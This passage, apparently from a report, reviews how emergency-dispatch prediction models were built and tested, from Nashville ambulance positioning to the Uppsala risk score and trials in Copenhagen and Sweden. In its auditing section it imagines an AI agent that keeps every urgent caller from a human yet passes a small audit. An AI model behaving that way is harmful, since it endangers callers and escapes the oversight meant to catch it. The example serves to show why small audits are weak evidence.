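where τ is the time to the next incident, each *w* is a feature such as rainfall or the number of recent crashes nearby, each β is a weight that the model learns from past records, and *y* is random error. They choose a form for *y* that makes τ follow an exponential distribution with mean e^(β·w), where β·w is short for the weighted sum. The number of incidents to expect in a zone over *H* hours follows from that:

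expected demand = *H* ÷ e^(β·w)

If the model uses a zone's features on a wet Friday to estimate an average of eight hours between crashes, the expected number of crashes there in a four-hour evening is 0.5.

The zones were squares a mile across. Most had too few crashes to support a model of their own, but a single model for the whole city would have ignored real differences between districts. Mukhopadhyay, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Allocation of Emergency Responders based on a Continuous-Time Incident Prediction Model*, therefore grouped squares with similar crash counts and road junctions, which improved the fit to new data by about 13%. They also tried to predict each accident's severity, using three classes. The model was right about 66% of the time. It rarely underestimated severity but overestimated it for nearly a third of accidents, and the researchers advised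 against dispatching vehicles based on such predictions.

### Two ambulances and three zones

Knowing where the next crash is likely can change which ambulance should go to the current one. For example, an invented city has a busy centre, A, a neighbouring zone, B, and a quiet edge, C. It has two ambulances, one waiting in A and the other in C. An ambulance takes 3 minutes to reach a call in its own zone, 6 to travel between A and B, 8 between B and C, and 14 between A and C.

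A call comes in from B. The dispatcher expects another one before the first crew is free, with a 60% chance that it comes from A and 20% each for B and C. The expected response time for that second call is

*p*(A) × *t*(A) + *p*(B) × *t*(B) + *p*(C) × *t*(C)

where *p* is the chance that the call comes from a zone and *t* is the time that the remaining ambulance needs to get there.

| Ambulance sent to B | This patient waits | The next patient waits, on average | Total |
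|---|---|---|---|
| The nearest, from A | 6 min | 0.6 × 14 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 10.6 min | 16.6 min |
| The other one, from C | 8 min | 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 14 = 5.8 min | 13.8 min |

Sending the nearest ambulance gets help to this patient 2 minutes sooner but delays help for the next patient by 4.8 minutes. Whether to send the other ambulance instead depends on how likely a second call is and how much a minute matters to each patient. If a minute matters equally to both, holding back the nearest ambulance is worthwhile only when the chance of a second call before the first crew is free exceeds 42% (2 ÷ 4.8). If a minute matters more than 2.4 times as much to this patient as to the next, the nearest ambulance should go even when a second call is certain.

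Some rules aim for a compromise without using simulation. *New Heuristics for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2024) describes one that rates each choice by how well prepared it would leave the worst-covered zone, divided by the travel time to the patient.

### What looking ahead gained

The 2019 system does something like the calculation above for a whole city. When a call arrives, it generates ten possible sequences of future incidents from the survival model. The candidates are the nearest vehicle and, in most of the tests, any other that would take at most one and a half times as long. (In the example, the ambulance from C would qualify, because 8 minutes is less than 9.) The system simulates each choice under all ten sequences, adds up the response times with less weight on later ones, and recommends the vehicle with the lowest average total.

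Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested it in simulation on 1,386 real traffic accidents from early 2017. They ran the test with the 26 stations Nashville had and again with fewer, because real crews also attend many other emergencies and so are busier than the accident records suggest. The last column below shows the average saving per accident across all 1,386 accidents.

| Stations | Accidents with a changed response time | Average saving on those | Average saving on all |
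|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 5 | 38.7 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
| 13 | 14 | 2.2 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 6 | 99 | 15.9 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 3 | 150 | 34.9 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

With all 26 stations, looking ahead hardly mattered because the nearest vehicle was nearly always the right one to send. It mattered more as the fleet got smaller, but the average doesn't show some bad outcomes. In the 13-station test, the people in one accident waited over 200 seconds longer than they would have under the nearest-vehicle rule. The researchers called sacrifices of that size unacceptable, and the system had no information on whether those people could safely wait that long.

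### Why the researchers turned to the time between calls

A year later, the same group had largely given up on choosing the vehicle at the moment of the call. Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues (2020) give two reasons in *Designing Emergency Response Pipelines*, both learned from first responders. Dispatch happens almost as soon as the report comes in, so crews and dispatchers see time spent optimising as time lost. It is also "almost impossible" to judge an incident's severity from a call, so holding back the nearest vehicle is too risky.

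The first reason is weaker than it looks. A dispatcher takes 5 to 10 seconds to send a vehicle, according to Pettet, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *On Algorithmic Decision Procedures in Emergency Response Systems*, and the 2019 system needed less than 0.4 seconds per incident. (It did use stored travel times. A live request for a route took about 0.2 seconds, and a search needs many of them.)

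Severity is the better reason, although "almost impossible" is too strong for medical calls in general. The Welsh pair judge severity from calls all day, but the ordinary ambulance service is already dealing with the patient while they listen, ask questions or wait for an update. In Nashville, the vehicle that a model might hold back is the patient's first help. *A Review of Emergency Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models* (Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues, 2020) also points out that services have to send someone whenever a vehicle is free. A dispatcher therefore can't hold a call open until the severity is clearer.

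Moving vehicles *between* calls avoids most of this conflict. In the three-zone city, the dispatcher can send the nearest ambulance from A, as usual, and tell the one in C to drive to A. If the next call comes after that 14-minute drive, its expected wait is 5.8 minutes. The total is then 11.8 minutes, lower than in either row of the table, and the patient in B waits no longer than usual. If the dispatcher ignores the advice, the ambulance stays in C, which is no worse than before. If it does move, anyone who then falls ill in C waits 14 minutes instead of 3.

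### Finding good positions

Deciding where to station ambulances is difficult because there are so many possible arrangements. With 20 ambulances and 30 stations that hold one each, there are about 7 × 10²⁵. Pettet and colleagues tried two shortcuts.

One treats each station as a queue. A patient's response time has two parts:

expected response time = expected wait for a free ambulance + travel time

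For a station with *c* ambulances, each able to finish μ jobs an hour, and *v* calls an hour, standard queueing theory gives the first part as

expected wait = (chance that all *c* are busy) ÷ (*c*μ − *v*)

as long as *v* is less than *c*μ. Suppose that a station gets a call every two hours on average and each job takes an hour. With one ambulance, the chance that it is busy is 0.5, and the expected wait is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or a full hour. With two, the chance that both are busy falls to 0.1, and the wait is 0.1 ÷ (2 − 0.5) hours, or 4 minutes. (Both figures assume that no other station helps out.) The method splits each zone's demand among the stations, with more going to the closer ones, and then places the ambulances one at a time wherever the next one lowers the total most.

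The queueing method doesn't account for what the ambulances are currently doing, so the researchers also tried a program that simulates possible futures for each ambulance separately. A central step then resolves any conflicts, such as two ambulances heading for the last space at one station.

The researchers trained the incident model on 35,858 incidents from 2018 and tested both methods on 2,728 from January 2019. In the best version of the queueing method, each zone counted only the stations within three miles. This version left typical response times about the same and shortened the slowest ones, arguably where improvement matters most. The ambulances moved every half hour, but by less than a mile on average. The simulation method did better still when the researchers gave it perfect knowledge of future incidents, which no real service has. With ordinary predictions, it could beat leaving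 the ambulances where they were, but poor settings easily worsened its results.

The test generously assumed that every job took the same time and that vehicles travelled in straight lines. The group had criticised the straight-line assumption in Nashville's own dispatch software the year before. The model also leaves out crews' preferences, and a real crew may object to having its breaks interrupted by a move every half hour.

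### What Nashville received

Nashville got planning tools while the dispatching tools were still experimental. Government Technology's *Data Drives Down Nashville’s Emergency Response Times* describes a dashboard, then being tested at the fire department, that shows managers where incidents are likely at different times. It also lets them add, move or remove stations and vehicles on a map and see the estimated effect on response times.

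The project was partly a response to what the department calls the vortex problem. Ambulances from outlying areas take patients to downtown hospitals, and the dispatcher sends them to another downtown call on their way back because they are the nearest vehicles. This is sensible for each call, but it keeps the ambulances downtown most of the time while people in their own districts wait.

Vanderbilt University's *Smart City project gives Nashville data-based planning tools* gives no measurements of response times before and after the city began using the tools. It reports that officials were already allocating their resources well, which would leave less to gain. Colleen Herndon, who managed the project for the city, valued the tools partly because they could help the department justify new stations. Justifying new stations may be their most realistic use, because planners have time to check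 an estimate with the crews who work in the district.

The published gains all seem to come from simulations or from calculations on past records, and the next section considers how far such tests can be trusted. In the 2017 paper, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculated that better station positions would have cut waiting times by about 16%, the largest clear figure. Their plan puts several vehicles in the busiest areas and covers the quiet ones from there. In *Hierarchical Planning for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Smart and Connected Communities* (2021), Pettet, Kochenderfer and colleagues split the citywide problem into smaller ones and beat earlier methods on Nashville data. But *Designing Decision Support Systems for Emergency Response* (2022) still describes building and deploying such systems as "in its infancy". *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Coordination for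 Emergency Responder Stationing* (2024) extends the tests to Seattle, where the researchers could find no public figure for the number of responders, so they assumed 25 and also tried 23 and 27.

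## How a model is tested before it goes live

Replaying past incidents on a computer, as the Nashville researchers did, is one of the cheapest tests of a model, and it harms nobody if the model is bad. Later tests cost more and involve real callers, so developers tend to work through them in roughly this order:

| Stage | Question |
|---|---|
| Test on past records | Could the model have sorted these calls well? |
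| Test on later records | Does it still work on calls from after the period it learned from? |
| Simulation | What might change if people followed its advice? |
| Silent trial | Does it work on live data, while nobody sees its output? |
| Supervised pilot | Can staff use it, with someone watching who can step in? |
| Randomised trial | Do decisions get better because of it? |
| Staged release | Does it hold up in wider use, and can the centre go back? |

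Few dispatch models get past the early stages of testing in the table. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published since 2021. Eleven built a model from past records, and none of those tested it on independently collected data. Only two were randomised trials. One tested a risk score from Uppsala, Sweden. That score has been through most of the stages and is the main example here.

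### Past records: the Uppsala risk score

In Uppsala, the nurses who answer emergency calls work through questions on a screen and give each patient one of four priorities, from 1A (a cardiac arrest, for example) down to 2B (the ambulance can wait). Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues asked whether software could rank the patients better from the same answers (*A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*, 2019).

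The researchers linked each call to what happened later in hospital, and trained one model for each of three outcomes: admission to a ward, critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), and death within two days. The models use gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each reducing the errors left by those before it. The inputs included the patient's age, the hour, the distance to hospital, the nurse's answers, and the priority recommended by the existing software. The risk score is the average of the three predictions, after some rescaling. The researchers trained the models on 24,608 patients from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on 13,595 from 2018.

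The main measure was *concordance*, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen patient who died within two days higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A tie counts as half. Random ranking gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The last column below is for NEWS, a widely used score based on vital signs such as pulse, which nobody can measure until the ambulance arrives.

| Outcome (2018 patients) | Nurses' priority | Risk score from the call | NEWS |
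|---|---|---|---|
| Admission to a ward | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Critical care | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Death within two days | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The risk score predicts every outcome better than the nurses' priorities do, but the comparison is a little unfair. The nurses have only four priorities to choose from, so nearly four in ten random pairs of patients tie, while the risk score has many decimal places and rarely produces ties. Spangler and colleagues also sorted the 2018 patients by risk score into four groups of the same sizes as the nurses' groups. The death rates in those groups imply a concordance of about 0.76 for deaths within two days, so the finer scale explains only a small part of the score's advantage.

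### Why this does not show that the nurses would do better with the score

The nurses weren't trying to predict hospital care. Someone with a severe allergic reaction needs an ambulance at once, but may need little from the hospital after the crew has treated him. When the score sorted the patients, the share of the top group who went on to critical care rose from 15% to 22%, and the share of the bottom group fell from 4% to 1%, as the researchers wanted. But in the bottom group, which is last in the queue, the share whom crews then rushed to hospital with lights and sirens rose from 1.7% to 6.1%, or from about 23 patients in the year to about 83.

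The outcomes in the records also depend on the nurses' decisions. If a nurse sends an ambulance quickly and the patient lives, the case counts in the two-day death figures as high priority given to someone who didn't die. Re-sorting the patients on paper can't show what would have happened to that patient if he had waited.

Spangler and colleagues started with 68,668 records and excluded 44% of them, including children, patients without a valid identity number and patients whom the crew treated and left at home. A nurse on the phone can't know which callers will stay at home. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running models inside hospital records, warns about exclusions like this, which depend on facts that emerge only after the prediction was due. Spangler and colleagues repeated the analysis with patients left at home or taken somewhere other than an emergency department, and the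 results barely changed. That is reassuring, but the check didn't cover patients whose records never matched.

The simplest objection to the study is that it compared software alone with nurses alone, so no nurse saw the score. A centre that bought the software would give it to its nurses, who might combine the score well with their own judgment, ignore it, or trust it on the wrong calls. The researchers claimed only to have shown that the method was feasible, and asked for a trial, preferably a randomised one.

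### Later records

Developers often test a model by *cross-validation*. They split the records into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until they have tested on every part. This can mean training a model on records from December and testing it on records from the previous March, but a live system has no future records to learn from. The Uppsala team also used cross-validation, but took its main results from 2018 records, which it did not extract until it had settled its methods. The two tests gave nearly identical figures (0.79 both times for deaths within two days), so the patterns had at least lasted into the following year.

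The researchers did not, however, expect their models to work well if another region installed them without retraining, partly because hospitals differ in whom they admit. They recommended training new models on local data. Duke University's innovation institute tests its models on separate community hospitals when it can, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*. Before building a model, it also sets targets relative to how well staff do without one, and it counts alerts per shift as well as errors.

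Even in Uppsala, poor data quality delayed the score's clinical use, according to *EMDAI*, a summary of the project by the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova. An update to the nurses' software in May 2019 improved the data, but the team then had to collect more of it. By the time of the trial, the model also used the nurses' typed notes and predicted mostly different outcomes, with the most weight on whether the crew's first check of the patient found anything abnormal. These changes answer the objection about allergic reactions fairly well, but the concordance figures from 2019 are for an earlier version of the score than the one dispatchers eventually saw.

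### Simulating the decision

The Uppsala team chose a narrow decision for the trial: which of two or more waiting low-priority patients should get the one free ambulance. In pilot data, dispatchers sent it to the patient with the highest National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 65.3% of the time. When the team drew random pairs of past patients, the model picked the right one in 70.3% of cases (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*).

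Developers can use a simulation like this to make a first guess at the benefit, here five percentage points, and so at how many decisions a trial needs. The team planned for 1,500, which looks low, because the usual formula for comparing two percentages gives nearly 1,400 for each of the trial's two arms when the gap is this small. The five-point guess assumes that dispatchers always follow the advice and that random pairs of patients resemble the pairs who really compete for an ambulance.

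### Simulated callers

Recordings of past calls aren't enough to test software that holds a conversation, because the software may ask the caller something the real call-taker never asked, and the recording won't contain an answer. So researchers have a large language model play the caller.

In *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), language models played both the caller and the dispatcher. The researchers described 32 kinds of emergency, based on American dispatch training material, and six kinds of caller, including a bystander, a relative and someone who speaks little English. For each test, the software turned a real hospital record into a short background story and chose a suitable caller. After every exchange, another program predicted the type of emergency and gave the artificial dispatcher the matching instructions. When the dispatcher tried to contact the police or fire service,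 a language model generated the reply.

Four physicians rated 100 of these conversations. They judged that the dispatcher had contacted the right other services in 94%, had told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%, and had given advice in 91%. They rated most of the advice as highly helpful. They were less satisfied with the number of questions, which got a middling mark in 37% of cases. The physicians mostly agreed on the 20 conversations they all rated, but their ratings differed significantly on two measures. One of these was whether the dispatcher had contacted the right services, so the 94% depends partly on which physician rated each conversation.

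The sample is also small. With 100 conversations, a score of 94% is compatible with a true rate of about 87% to 98%. The conversations are spread over 32 kinds of emergency, or about three each, which is far too few to tell whether the system is bad at handling, say, choking. None of the seven questions for the physicians covered whether the dispatcher had identified the right emergency or urgency. The study also reports that the system responded fastest in life-threatening cases, in 1.8 seconds on average, but the study calculated those times from the transcripts and never measured the software's speed.

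The simulated callers are a bigger problem than the numbers. Caller and dispatcher drew on the same reference material, and the researchers set the tone of both with the same five real 911 transcripts. A caller built this way will probably describe a cardiac arrest in terms the dispatcher has a good chance of recognising. A real caller who hasn't read that material might say that her husband is "sort of snoring". Li and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can't fully reproduce extreme emotion or background noise.

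Real systems also have to turn speech into text before they can analyse it. Lee and colleagues summarise a French study of acted emergency calls in which a widely used speech recogniser got about 36% of the words wrong. The best recogniser still got 16% wrong after training on similar calls.

No human dispatcher took part in the study either, so it can't show whether one would notice the system's mistakes. Simulated callers could help test this. *Sim911* (2024) describes a system that already uses them to train Nashville's call-takers on 57 types of incident. A centre could give half of its trainees a decision-support tool during such calls and see which half catches more mistakes.

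### Silent trials

In a *silent trial*, which some hospitals call shadow mode, the model runs on live data but its output is hidden from operators. *The silent trial* describes a model that estimated which infants had an obstructed kidney. Its concordance was 0.90 in earlier tests but 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. Doctors didn't act on these predictions because they hadn't seen them. The infants' ages, the image format and the mix of left and right kidneys had all changed. After the team dealt with these problems, concordance recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

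In a dispatch centre, a silent trial can catch broken links between computers and predictions that arrive too late. A model may do very well on a call-taker's finished notes, but those notes may be only half a line long when the dispatcher has to pick an ambulance. Managers can also use the trial to see how many alerts a shift would bring, and choose the alert threshold before anyone has to answer them. However, if the model detects a cardiac arrest that the call-taker has missed, nobody finds out until later, and the centre has to decide in advance whether it can accept that.

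Silent trials are not always easy to distinguish from training. From April to August 2025, Scottish ambulance call handlers worked as usual while the company Corti received copies of the audio from their 999 calls, according to the Scottish Ambulance Service's *Emergency Call Artificial Intelligence Pilot Trial*. Callers could opt out. The handlers saw no output, but the stated purpose was for the model to learn how people in Scotland describe illness, which sounds more like training than testing. Helse Bergen's *Artificial Intelligence Support in Medical Emergency Calls (AISMEC)* separates the stages more clearly for a Norwegian model meant to detect strokes in emergency calls. It plans a test on a new set of past calls and, only if that succeeds, a possible shadow-mode test as a separate project.

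*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found no standard method for silent trials and cites another review that found no formal guidance. A centre that announces a successful silent trial should therefore also publish how long the trial ran, how many calls it covered and what counted as an error.

### How many calls without an error?

Suppose that auditors check *n* calls and find no errors. The true error rate, *p*, may still be above zero, because a system that makes mistakes can have a lucky run. The chance of *n* correct calls in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

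(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 calls without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%.

An error rate of 0.1% sounds safe, but it is an average over all calls, and most calls are not the dangerous ones. In the Uppsala study, 1.2% of patients died within two days. If a system's important job is to recognise those patients, only they count towards *n*:

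| Calls without an error | Upper bound, all calls | Patients who die within two days | Upper bound on the share of *them* that the system misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 4 | over 50% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 36 | about 8% |
| 25,000 | 0.012% | about 300 | about 1% |

Uppsala's whole test year supplied 13,595 usable patients, so the last row would take nearly two years.

Non-emergency lines are even harder to audit because so few calls are urgent. If 20 in every 10,000 calls are urgent, as in the earlier invented example, a sample of 300 calls has a 55% chance of containing none. An agent that kept every urgent caller from reaching a person would therefore pass the audit more often than not. The New Orleans spokesman's statement that staff had found "100 percent" of calls properly processed means little without the number of calls checked, and preferably the number that should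 have gone to a person.

The rule also holds only if the audited calls are a fair sample, the auditors recognise an error when they hear one, and the system stays the same. In practice, systems often change. The Uppsala team froze its model at the start of the trial but retrained it twice over nearly four years, once because performance seemed to be at risk and once when a second region joined. Each time a model changes, the earlier run of correct calls becomes weaker evidence about the new version.

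### Letting the model influence real calls

A supervised pilot is the first stage in which staff see the model's output and can act on it. San Diego County began with five minutes at a time. The European Emergency Number Association (EENA, 2024) describes pilots of translation, triage and other tools in call centres in eight countries. Pilots are good for finding practical problems, such as a misplaced button or an alert that arrives while the dispatcher is on the radio, but they are usually too small to prove that a tool is safe.

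They also can't easily show that the tool *caused* an improvement, since new colleagues or a quiet month could have the same effect. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning the advice to cases at random. In the Uppsala trial, the computer calculated a score for every group of waiting patients but showed it for only about half, so the control arm was in effect a silent trial. To limit possible harm, the team included only adults a nurse had already given a low priority, and a committee monitored safety. Dispatchers left out cases where something else mattered more, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold, and remained free to disagree with the score. Their choices improved modestly.

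After a good trial, a centre still has to move from a few users to all of them. Sweden did this by region with automatic alerts to volunteers who live near an emergency. EENA's *From manual routines to life-saving automation* reports that three regions had the automatic alerts in 2024, and that a step that had taken staff 20 to 30 seconds took less than two. The article is promotional, and faster alerts help only if they go out for the right calls. But if the alerts had gone wrong, the other regions would still have been working in the old way, a protection that London's ambulance service did not have in 1992.

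Dispatchers who use the model to choose ambulances every day for two years may be slow without it if it fails. A centre can prevent this by running an occasional shift, or part of one, without the model. This also gives the centre a new comparison of dispatch with and without the model.

### What the go-live decision should record

Before a model goes live, someone should write down what the dispatch centre has decided and on what evidence. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* gives a hospital example, in which an NHS team used its shadow-mode results to choose settings and prepare a formal safety case before live use. A dispatch centre's record needs at least five things.

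**The intended use** should be narrow enough that staff can tell when a situation falls outside it. "Supports prioritisation" is too vague, but the Uppsala trial's rule would be specific enough. It covers adults with priority 2A or 2B when more of them are waiting than there are free ambulances. The same model might help with 1A patients, but the trial excluded them.

The choice of **threshold** needs to be justified. In the 2019 study, a threshold that caught 95% of the patients who would die within two days also flagged 70% of the others. For every 10,000 patients, it would flag about 7,000 to catch 114 of the 120 who would die in that time. This may be acceptable if a flag prompts a nurse to look again, but not if it triggers a lights-and-sirens response. Lee and colleagues recommend a separate threshold for each task.

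**Subgroup results** should come with the number of cases in each group, since finding no problems among 40 patients is weak evidence. Spangler and colleagues checked how well predicted risks matched real ones by age, sex, priority and type of complaint. Every score they tested, including NEWS, underestimated the risk of death within two days for the oldest quarter of patients. They didn't report results by the caller's language, which a centre in a city with many immigrants would want to see.

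The fallback covers what staff do when the model is down, the audio breaks up, or the model's confidence is low. Its description should name the procedure and give the date staff last practised it.

Someone in a named role on every shift should be able to switch the model off. If only the supplier or a manager who works office hours can do so, the night shift won't be able to stop the model, even during a major emergency. The centre should also record who reviews the model's performance, how often, and what result would lead it to retire the model. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers recommending such arrangements but little direct evidence of how organisations carry them out. A supervisor who switches the model off should have to log the time and the reason, but shouldn't have to prove first that the model was wrong.

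## Two randomised trials of advice to dispatchers

Lee and colleagues found two randomised trials in which dispatchers received a model's advice on some real cases and not on others. In Copenhagen, the model recognised more cardiac arrests than the staff did, but its advice made no measurable difference to how many the staff recognised. In central Sweden, advice from a model of modest accuracy changed which patient got the ambulance.

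### Copenhagen: a warning during the call

Copenhagen's emergency medical service covers 1.8 million people and handles about 130,000 emergency calls a year. Its dispatchers are nurses and paramedics, who also answer the calls. When they suspect a cardiac arrest, they send an ambulance and a vehicle carrying a doctor, and talk the caller through chest compressions.

In the trial by Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a model recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from the words spoken so far in the call. Once the probability passed a fixed threshold, the computer randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group a conspicuous warning appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, while in the other the computer logged the time of the warning but didn't show it.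 Dispatchers could ignore a warning, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send the ambulance and the doctor at once.

The trial ran from September 2018 to the end of 2019. All the dispatchers took part, and each could get a warning on one call and none on the next.

| | Warning shown (318 arrests) | Warning hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
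| Average time until the model's warning | 1.39 min | 1.33 min |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised it | 1.7 min | 1.7 min |
| Dispatcher began compression instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The difference in recognition is 2.6 percentage points (P = .15), so if the warnings had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. The paper also gives 93.7% for the first group, which would fit 296 of 316 arrests instead of 296 of 318. A standard test on 296 of 318 gives a P value nearer .23, which doesn't change the conclusion.

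The warnings didn't save time either. They came about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised the arrest, whether or not anyone could see them.

The weakest point may have come after recognition. Dispatchers recognised 600 of the 654 arrests but began compression instructions in only 414. Only 25 callers could not reach the patient, so access explains little of that gap. Some callers may have been too frail or too frightened to do compressions, and a cardiac arrest warning does not help with that.

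The model was about as accurate on live calls as it had been on past recordings, so a centre that checked only its accuracy would not have found a problem. It identified 85.0% of cardiac arrests on live calls, compared with 84.1% on recordings, and its specificity was 97.4%, compared with 97.3%.

### Where the 17.8% comes from

The model processed 169,049 calls, and 1,110 of them concerned a cardiac arrest that Denmark's national registry later confirmed. (The count leaves out arrests that happened in front of an ambulance crew.) That is fewer than one call in 150. With 167,939 other calls, the figures work out as follows:

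true warnings = 0.850 × 1,110 ≈ 944

false warnings = (1 − 0.974) × 167,939 ≈ 4,366

positive predictive value = 944 ÷ (944 + 4,366) ≈ 17.8%

The dispatchers' sensitivity was 77.5% and their specificity 99.6%. The same calculation gives about 860 true suspicions and 672 false ones, so their positive predictive value was about 56%. The model's sensitivity was 7.5 points higher and its specificity 2.2 points lower, but the difference in specificity applies to 150 times as many calls. The model therefore found about 84 more arrests than the dispatchers and raised nearly 3,700 more false alarms, or 44 for each extra arrest.

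False alarms would have required fewer extra ambulances than that ratio suggests. There were 4,283 across both groups, and in 2,764 of them the patient got the full response anyway, presumably because something else was seriously wrong. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that obeying every warning would have added 1,519 ambulance dispatches to the 56,449 the service made, an increase of 2.7%. Dispatchers would have recognised 54 more arrests, one for every 28 extra dispatches. That may be worthwhile, but the trial can't show whether it is, because it didn't test whether more patients would have survived. The estimate also leaves out the time spent on callers who start compressions on somebody whose heart is beating.

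### The calls that dropped out

The computer randomised 5,242 calls, but the main analysis covers 654. It excludes most of the others because the registry showed no cardiac arrest, and the rest for reasons such as the call being a repeat or somebody having already started compressions. These exclusions are defensible for testing whether dispatchers recognise more real arrests, since a warning on a screen can't change whether the patient's heart has stopped, but they limit what the result means.

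The arrests the model missed, about 15% of the total, never entered the comparison. Those it flagged seem to have been easier for people as well: without any warning, dispatchers recognised 90.5% of them, against 77.5% of all arrests. That left at most 9.5 points to gain. The researchers had planned the trial around a gain of 10 points, a figure from an earlier study, so perfect obedience to the warnings could not have produced the effect they were looking for. (They also planned for 712 calls and ended up with 654, which matters much less.)

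The analysis also can't show whether dispatchers relax when no warning appears. During the trial, they could learn very little from an empty screen, because the computer hid half the warnings and the model was often switched off. In everyday use, an empty screen would seem to mean that the model had found nothing. A dispatcher half inclined to believe that a snoring man is asleep might then stop asking questions. Lee and colleagues summarise a later analysis of a cardiac arrest model already in use. The arrests that model missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing, or a language barrier. A person could easily misjudge those calls too, so false reassurance would do the most harm there. To measure that harm, researchers would have to randomise calls *before* the model has flagged anything, and count all the arrests in each group.

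The main comparison also does not cover how the warnings affected the other four-fifths of flagged calls. Dispatchers may have rightly ignored nearly all the false alarms, or some may have sent a doctor to a patient who had fainted.

A quarter of the calls that came in during the trial went unprocessed because the servers were too small. Blomberg and colleagues report that the downtime fell evenly across the day and across cardiac arrests and other calls, and they extended the trial to make up for it, so it probably didn't bias the comparison. But it made the system much less useful than you would expect from its accuracy. A model that catches 85% of arrests but runs on 75% of calls catches about 64% of all arrests, fewer than the dispatchers recognised by themselves.

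Because each dispatcher worked in both groups, some may have learned from the warnings and become better at recognising arrests without them. That would shrink the difference between the groups. The researchers mention this weakness and say they should have trained the dispatchers more. They registered the trial only in August 2019, almost a year after it began.

### Sweden: two patients and one ambulance

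The Swedish trial tested a much later version of the Uppsala risk score. It ran from February 2021 to December 2024 in Uppsala, and neighbouring Västmanland joined for the last six months. At each centre, two or three nurses answer the calls and one dispatcher sends the ambulances.

Both centres usually hold an ambulance back for the next urgent call, so mainly low-priority patients have to wait. The protocol, *Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low-Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)* (2021), describes them as often elderly, with symptoms that could have many causes. When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher ticked the waiting patients who could reasonably have it and pressed a button. The computer then randomly assigned those patients, as a group, to the intervention or control arm. In the intervention arm, a mark appeared beside the patient with the highest risk score, in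 red if the model's confidence was high and in orange otherwise. In the control arm, no mark appeared. In both arms, the dispatcher then talked to the nurses who had taken the calls before choosing which patient got the ambulance.

Spangler and colleagues judged the choices by the crew's first measurement of NEWS, the vital-signs score. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, or to one tied for the highest. Partly because of ties, random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time.

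The crews didn't know which arm a patient was in, and the model had not learned to predict NEWS. The researchers argue that NEWS therefore favours neither the model nor the dispatchers. That is mostly fair, but they had weighted the model's four predictions so that the combined score would behave like NEWS, while the dispatchers may have been judging urgency in some other way. The patient who waits is also measured later, and may be better or worse by then.

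| | Control (585 situations) | Intervention (660 situations) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance went first to the patient with the highest NEWS | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Ambulance went first to the patient with the highest risk score | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Average lead in NEWS of the patient who went first | 0.62 | 1.08 |

The middle row shows that the mark changed what dispatchers did, and the top row shows that the change was an improvement overall. Dispatchers beat chance by 12.6 points with the mark and by 6.8 points without it.

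The trial reports this as an *odds ratio*. The odds of a correct choice were 0.683 ÷ 0.317, or 2.15, with the mark and 0.625 ÷ 0.375, or 1.67, without it. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.29. The published figure, adjusted for missing measurements, is 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63. The mark led to one more correct choice in every 17 situations, but the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 11 percentage points.

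The Uppsala researchers also checked the choices against what happened to the patients afterwards, such as treatment by the crew and admission to hospital. The patient who was sicker by that measure went first in 69.6% of situations with the mark and 63.0% without it (odds ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.72). The difference in the average NEWS lead was not statistically significant (P = .086).

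All of these measures concern the order of the queue, and none shows that patients recovered better because of it. A trial would need to be far larger to detect such a benefit among people whom a nurse has already judged not to be urgent.

Dispatchers also chose faster with the mark. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96, though the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. The mark may have helped staff end unproductive arguments, or staff may have cut short the conversation with the nurses, which was the main check on the model.

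### How firm the Swedish result is

The lower end of the confidence interval is 1.00, which means no effect, so small problems with the data matter a lot.

The trial stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because one of the researchers needed the results for a doctoral thesis. The smaller sample made the results less precise. Stopping early is most misleading when researchers keep checking the results and stop at a favourable moment. That is less of a concern here because the researchers wrote the main analysis using made-up data before they extracted the real outcomes.

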